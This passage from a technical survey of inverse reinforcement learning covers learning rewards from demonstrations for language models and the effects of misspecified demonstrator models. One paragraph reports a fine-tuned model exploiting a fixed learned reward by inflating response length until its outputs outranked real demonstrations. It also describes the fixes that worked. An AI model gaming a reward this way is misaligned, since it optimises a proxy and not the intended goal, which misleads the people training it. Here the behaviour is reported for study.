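The first term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The expression inside the square is Cao and colleagues' formula for a reward that explains a given policy, so the second term penalises large rewards. This penalty needs no new network, because a language model's scores for each possible token can serve as Q. The ordinary loss doesn't depend on the overall level of these scores, but the penalty links the levels at neighbouring positions.

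Wulfmeier and colleagues tested inverse soft Q-learning on summarising, translation and school mathematics problems, using T5 models with up to 3 billion parameters and a PaLM 2 model. They compared it with ordinary fine-tuning, with and without an entropy bonus, and with GAIL, which had to start from a fine-tuned T5 model and was hard to stabilise on PaLM 2. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, inverse soft Q-learning improved task performance slightly and the variety of responses more, and it overfitted less on small data sets. Each update took 4 to 44 per cent longer, depending on model size.

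These gains didn't require the model to generate text during training. Adding the model's own responses increased variety further but barely improved performance. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that this is because a model can't take back a token, so it has little chance to learn to recover from mistakes.

The model's own responses did matter for the reward. When training included some of them, a response's total reward had a rank correlation of 0.64 with a standard score for summaries and 0.43 with one for translations. The correlation was only 0.17 for mathematics, where the score depends only on the final number but the reward covers every token. Rewards from ordinary fine-tuning had correlations close to zero on all three tasks.

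### Where the demonstrations leave Q open

Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, object to computing rewards from a Q-function learned in this way. They argue that matching the demonstrator's occupancy measure makes only the average Bellman error zero. The Bellman error is r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − Q(s, a), where r is the true reward. If it is +1 for one action and −1 for another equally common action, the average is zero, but the reward computed from Q is wrong by 1 for both actions.

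Garg and colleagues define the reward from Q, so Q has no Bellman error under that reward. But this doesn't make the reward the demonstrator's, because many Q-functions give the same behaviour and the penalty determines which one is learned.

Kang and colleagues' alternative, GLADIUS, assumes that one anchor action in each state has a known reward. It maximises the likelihood of the demonstrated actions while minimising the squared Bellman error for the anchors. The true error depends on the average value of the possible next states, but each transition in the data includes only one of them. If the next state's value is 0 or 10 with equal probability, even the correct Q has an average squared error of 25γ². GLADIUS therefore trains a second network to predict the average of V(s′), and uses it to subtract the part of the error that comes from chance. It alternates between updating the two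 networks and needs no model of the transitions. The reward is Q minus γ times the second network's prediction.

The guarantee applies only to states that the demonstrator reaches, and finite data may not include every action in those states. In a simulated bus-engine problem, the true reward for keeping an engine fell from −1 at the lowest mileage level to −10 at the highest. With 50 demonstrations, GLADIUS's estimates were within 8 per cent of the true reward at the five lowest levels. At the highest level, where the data contained no example of keeping the engine, it estimated −13.7. Two other methods estimated about −9.6 there, but they were given the transitions and correctly assumed that the reward was linear.

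This problem is much worse for text. A typical fine-tuning set has one response per prompt, so it shows only one of tens of thousands of possible tokens at each position. No token has a known reward to anchor the others, so the rewards for tokens not shown depend on the penalty and on how the network generalises. This may be why Wulfmeier and colleagues needed the model's own responses to get consistently informative rewards.

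### Comparing demonstrations with the model's own responses

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, keep the max-min problem but replace the entropy with a penalty for moving away from a reference model:

max over r, min over π { E_E[r] − E_π[r] + β KL(π || π_ref) }.

As in relative entropy IRL, the reward describes how the demonstrator differs from a baseline.

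They illustrate the benefit with three possible responses, a uniform reference model and one demonstration. Fine-tuning gives the demonstrated response a probability of 1. IRL with rewards between 0 and β gives it 0.58 and each of the others 0.21. The limit on the reward causes this difference, since without it the demonstrated response's probability under IRL would also approach 1.

Their first algorithm trains a separate reward model. With 10,000 demonstrations and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, it produced higher-scoring responses than fine-tuning did. However, the model that scored the responses had also selected the demonstrations.

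The second algorithm has no separate reward model. It raises the probability of each demonstration and lowers that of a response the model wrote itself. If these responses always came from the current model, the term that lowers their probability would average to zero in the exact gradient, because probabilities add to one, and only the fine-tuning gradient would remain. The algorithm differs from fine-tuning because it reuses older responses and passes the comparison through a logistic loss. On a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, it raised the average score on six benchmarks from 59.5 to 61.0 per cent. SPIN, an earlier self-play method, also reached 61.0.

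### Why Z cancels in pairwise comparisons

Preference data make the partition function unnecessary. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person comparing two responses to the same prompt x prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁))). With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy is π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), which rearranges to r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x). Both responses have the same Z(x), so it cancels from r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this to fit the policy to the comparisons without computing Z or training a sampler. Because of this cancellation, comparisons can't determine the level of the reward for each prompt. A demonstration has no rejected response to subtract, so its log-probability still contains log Z(x).

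### A second stage after fine-tuning

Recent work mostly uses IRL to get more out of demonstrations after fine-tuning. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 4,000 responses that GPT-5.1 had written for adults or children. Their reward comes from a classifier that separates these responses from the model's own, using only eight features, which cover helpfulness, harmlessness, topic and length. As training proceeds, they keep refitting the classifier to the model's latest responses. Another language model judged the results against the original model:

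| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 79.0% |
| Learned reward, no fine-tuning | 72.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then helpfulness and harmlessness scores as reward | 73.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 82.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then learned reward | 85.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then learned reward without refitting | 58.1% |

The learned reward improved a fine-tuned model but didn't replace fine-tuning. With only 500 demonstrations, however, the reward alone reached 64.6 per cent, compared with 57.9 per cent for fine-tuning. The ranking also varied between models. On a fine-tuned Gemma model, the learned reward reached 61.8 per cent, while simply using the helpfulness and harmlessness scores reached 75.9 per cent.

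When the reward stayed fixed (last row of the table), the model's average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. The classifier had learned that longer responses were more likely to be demonstrations, and by the end it ranked the model's responses above real demonstrations in about 92 per cent of pairs. With refitting, responses stayed near 648 tokens. Removing length from the features also solved the problem, and the fixed reward then reached 83.7 per cent.

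Others want a reusable reward. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* learns one from worked solutions and uses it to train a model, choose between its answers and locate errors in its reasoning. Wiliński and colleagues describe concurrent work by Damani and colleagues that combines a demonstration classifier with automatic answer checks. The checks reward correctness, while the classifier discourages responses that pass the checks but don't resemble the demonstrations.

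## Demonstrators who do not fit the assumed noise

The MaxEnt model assumes that the probability of a mistake falls exponentially with the reward it loses. In the one-parameter fit to the driver with three routes, each extra minute made a route 2.9 times less probable. The driver's actual shares of 70, 20 and 10 per cent fall by a factor of 3.5 from the first route to the second and 2 from the second to the third. That misfit is small, but people also depart from the model when they differ in skill, repeat the same mistake, or treat two routes as one.

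### One reward, two levels of skill

Suppose a veteran and a novice want the same thing but the novice errs more often. The usual model gives each demonstrator k an inverse temperature β_k:

p_k(τ) = exp(β_k r(τ)) / Z_k, where Z_k = Σ exp(β_k r(τ)).

When β is zero, the demonstrator chooses at random, and as β grows, the demonstrator gets closer to always choosing the best trajectory. If each minute of travel lowers the reward by 1 for both a veteran driver with β = 2 and a novice with β = 0.5, the veteran takes the fastest of the three routes on 87 per cent of trips and the novice on 51 per cent.

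As with a single driver, behaviour determines only the product of β and the reward. A penalty of 10 per minute, with a β of 0.2 for the veteran and 0.05 for the novice, would produce the same trips. If the drivers share a reward, we can infer from their trips that the veteran's β is four times the novice's, but not either value.

A wrong β only rescales the reward when there is a single demonstrator, but with several it can distort the trade-offs between features. Suppose each minute and each turn lowers both drivers' reward by 1. The veteran takes the quicker of two roads that differ by a minute 88 per cent of the time, and the novice takes the straighter of two roads that differ by a turn 62 per cent of the time. A learner that gives both drivers β = 1 infers a penalty of 2 per minute and 0.5 per turn. It would accept three extra turns to save a minute, which is a bad trade for both drivers.

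Demonstrators may also want different things, in which case their reward weights differ in direction and not just in scale. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) fits a mixture of MaxEnt models that sorts unlabelled trajectories into groups with separate weights. On 20 trajectories from one expert who liked grass and another who liked rocks, the method separated the two preferences. It also looks for obstacles that everyone avoids, but it wrongly marked some ordinary squares as forbidden because neither expert had visited them.

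### When many demonstrators repeat a mistake

A low β describes someone who makes many random mistakes, but not someone who makes the same mistake every time, because for any positive β, the best action in a single choice is also the most frequent.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the noise model with a declared bound on how much reward each demonstrator loses compared with the best policy. The learner keeps every reward under which all the demonstrators stay within their bounds. These conditions are linear, so a linear program can find such a reward in small problems.

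Kim and colleagues prove that MaxEnt with a fixed β for each demonstrator can fail even when one demonstrator is nearly perfect. In their counterexample, there are two actions, and the first is better. One careful demonstrator almost always takes the first, and many careless ones always take the second. MaxEnt adds up everyone's log-probabilities, so the careless demonstrators can outweigh the careful one. If the careful demonstrator's β is ten times theirs, eleven careless demonstrators are enough for MaxEnt to rank the second action higher. Under the bounds, the careful demonstrator's choices rule out any strong preference for the second action, and the careless demonstrators' choices rule out nothing. The number of careless demonstrators needed to reverse MaxEnt's ranking rises as their β falls, so it would be much larger for a learner that gave them a β close to zero.

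The main experiment used a 20 by 20 grid with 20 shortcut portals. A demonstrator who doesn't know about a portal walks as if it weren't there, so the errors are systematic. The score is the gap, under the learned reward, between the optimal policy and the policy that is best for the true reward, so lower is better.

| Demonstrators | Method | One demonstrator | Twenty demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
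| Each knows one more portal than the last | Declared bounds | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more portal than the last | MaxEnt | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | Declared bounds | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | MaxEnt | 0.564 | 0.550 |

In a second experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model learned from up to five demonstrators, each of whom could use only one of five arithmetic tools. The learned model ranked a correct response above a nearly correct one 70 per cent of the time with the declared bounds and 32 per cent with MaxEnt, which is worse than guessing. Most demonstrations of any given tool were wrong, and MaxEnt learned to rank the common errors higher.

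In the grid test, Kim and colleagues set β to 1 for every demonstrator, including the one who knew all 20 portals, so it is not a fair test of separate inverse temperatures. They also required the rewards to sum to one over 2,000 state-action pairs. At β = 1, a reward spread over many of those pairs predicts almost random behaviour, so a higher β might have helped MaxEnt.

The alternative also makes strong assumptions, because its bounds must be loose enough to keep the true reward but tight enough to exclude many others. When the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data. Even correct bounds always admit a constant reward, so the learner needs another rule to choose among the rewards that remain. Kim and colleagues choose the reward that best separates the average demonstrator from a policy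 known to be poor.

### Which wrong models are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors in the behaviour model still let a learner infer a reward that ranks every policy correctly. Such a reward may differ from the true one by scale, by potential shaping, or by changes that average out over the possible next states. They prove that for maximum causal entropy, the only harmless error is a wrong weight on the entropy term, which is equivalent to a wrong β. Any other error can change the ranking, even with unlimited data.

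If only the best policy has to be correct, the demonstrator's noise can differ more from what the learner assumes, but this depends on the model. The Boltzmann-rational model, which adds an inverse temperature to the action-based model from the taxi study, identifies the best policies correctly for any demonstrator who takes every action sometimes and the best action most often.

Maximum causal entropy lacks this tolerance. Suppose one road leads straight to work, and another leads to a junction where two roads continue to work. The direct route has a reward of −0.5 and the other two have a reward of 0. A Boltzmann-rational driver with β = 1 takes the direct route on 38 per cent of trips and each of the others on 31 per cent. A MaxEnt learner treats the most frequent route as the best, so it infers that the direct route is better than the others by 0.19, when it is worse by 0.5.

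The older assumption of a perfectly optimal demonstrator does worse still. Skalse and Abate found that it tolerates no misspecification at all.

### How small an error can matter

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that if the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, the learned reward can be as far from the true one as an unrelated reward. The paper uses a distance that is 0 when two rewards rank all policies alike, 1 when they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 when they are unrelated. In 2022, Skalse and Abate had expected a nearly correct discount factor to give a nearly correct reward.

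For example, suppose a driver can go to work directly or through junction B. The driver discounts each later step by a factor of 0.98, but the learner assumes 0.99. If the reward for driving to B rises by 99 and the reward for driving from B to work falls by 100, the changes cancel under the assumed discount, since 99 − 0.99 × 100 = 0, so the learner can't tell the altered reward from the original. Under the true discount, they leave a gain of 99 − 98 = 1, which may make the route through B look best. Changes ten times as large leave a gain of 10, so large enough changes can outweigh any real preference for the direct route.

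Wrong transition probabilities cause similar problems. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid where an agent that tries to move right is equally likely to go straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One reward might give 1 for each outcome, while another gives −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so they produce the same behaviour on the slippery grid. If the agent later stops slipping, moving right earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

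Even nearly correct data doesn't guarantee a nearly correct reward. A driver who slightly dislikes travel time (θ = 0.01) takes the fastest of the three routes on 33.7 per cent of trips, while one who slightly likes it (θ = −0.01) does so on 33.0 per cent. A small error in these shares can therefore reverse the inferred preference. Excluding tiny rewards doesn't solve the problem in general, because a large reward can consist mostly of shaping that has no effect on behaviour.

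These are worst-case results, since a single bad pair of rewards is enough to break the guarantee. A learner that penalises large rewards would be unlikely to choose the one with changes of 99 and 100. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the allowed rewards might remove the problem, if the true reward is still allowed. Experimental results are less extreme. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite work by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of human behaviour caused large errors in the reward, but better models reduced them.

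### Separating preferences from irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that we can't learn a demonstrator's mistakes along with the reward from behaviour alone, because behaviour isn't enough to separate the two. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. A reward and planner fit the behaviour if the planner, applied to the reward, produces the observed policy.

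Many absurd explanations fit a demonstrator's behavior perfectly. A driver who always takes the fastest route may want to arrive early and be good at planning. The driver may also want nothing and follow a fixed routine, or may want a long trip and reliably choose the worst way to get one. In the MaxEnt model, the last explanation corresponds to reversing the signs of both β and the reward, which leaves their product unchanged. Watching the driver in more cities wouldn't rule it out, because the reversal leaves the predicted behavior the same in every environment.

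A preference for simple explanations doesn't help either. Any complete explanation lets us compute the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. The fixed-routine explanation adds almost nothing to that description, so it is close to the minimum length. Reversing both signs makes an explanation only slightly longer.

The explanation that people would consider reasonable is probably longer, because it has to specify their biases in detail, though Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as a conjecture. For example, seeing an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The formal results also assume a reasonable programming language for measuring length, since one could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character.

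Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair". People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. A learner needs some of these assumptions too. One is that β is positive, which rules out interpreting a driver as wanting a long trip and always failing to get one. Kim and colleagues' declared bounds are another.

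Other researchers have tried to develop more realistic planners. Skalse and Abate mention models of people who discount the future hyperbolically or dislike risk. They also mention an attempt by Rohin Shah and colleagues to learn the planner and the reward in separate steps, which ran into significant practical difficulties. One could also ask the driver what they want. The answer is itself behaviour, so using it requires assuming that people mostly mean what they say, but that assumption is easier to defend than a complete theory of their mistakes.

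### Listing a route twice

The exponential model also depends on how the researcher counts the options. Three equally good routes each get a probability of one third. If the map lists one of them twice, perhaps because it records two lanes as separate roads, each of the four entries gets a probability of one quarter. The duplicated route's total probability rises from one third to one half, although nothing has changed for the driver.

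The error ends up in the fitted reward. If the driver uses the three routes equally, fitting has to lower the reward of the duplicated route by log 2, or 0.69. At the earlier penalty of 1.06 per minute, this is equivalent to adding 39 seconds to the trip.

The problem is harder to avoid for a robot arm, because every motion has countless near copies and some motions have more than others. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) proposes a model in which near copies share probability. The simplest such correction divides each entry's weight by its number of copies, which gives the two duplicates one sixth each and restores the route's share to one third. In a user study, Bobu and colleagues found that their model explained people's choices better than the exponential model did. They also tested it on people's demonstrations for a seven-jointed arm. This kind of correction needs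 a measure of similarity, so the researcher has to decide which differences between trajectories matter to people.

### What the exponential model has in its favour

The exponential form can also describe a demonstrator who makes no mistakes. In the economic models that Rawat and Rust survey, the same rule describes optimal choices made for reasons partly hidden from the observer. These models treat the hidden reasons as random shocks, and β is the inverse of the shocks' scale.

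The model also has some empirical support. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that noisy rationality explains human behaviour better on various data sets, but they add that repeated mistakes distort its inferences. Unlike a set of feasible rewards, the model assigns a probability to every trajectory, so it can forecast how trips will divide between routes, and anyone can check the forecast against new trips.

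How much a wrong noise model matters depends on how the reward will be used. The rewards learned for Google Maps had to produce routes that people would take, which could be checked against withheld trips. Someone who wants to know what drivers value has no equivalent test, because a wrong reward combined with a wrong noise model can predict every trip correctly.
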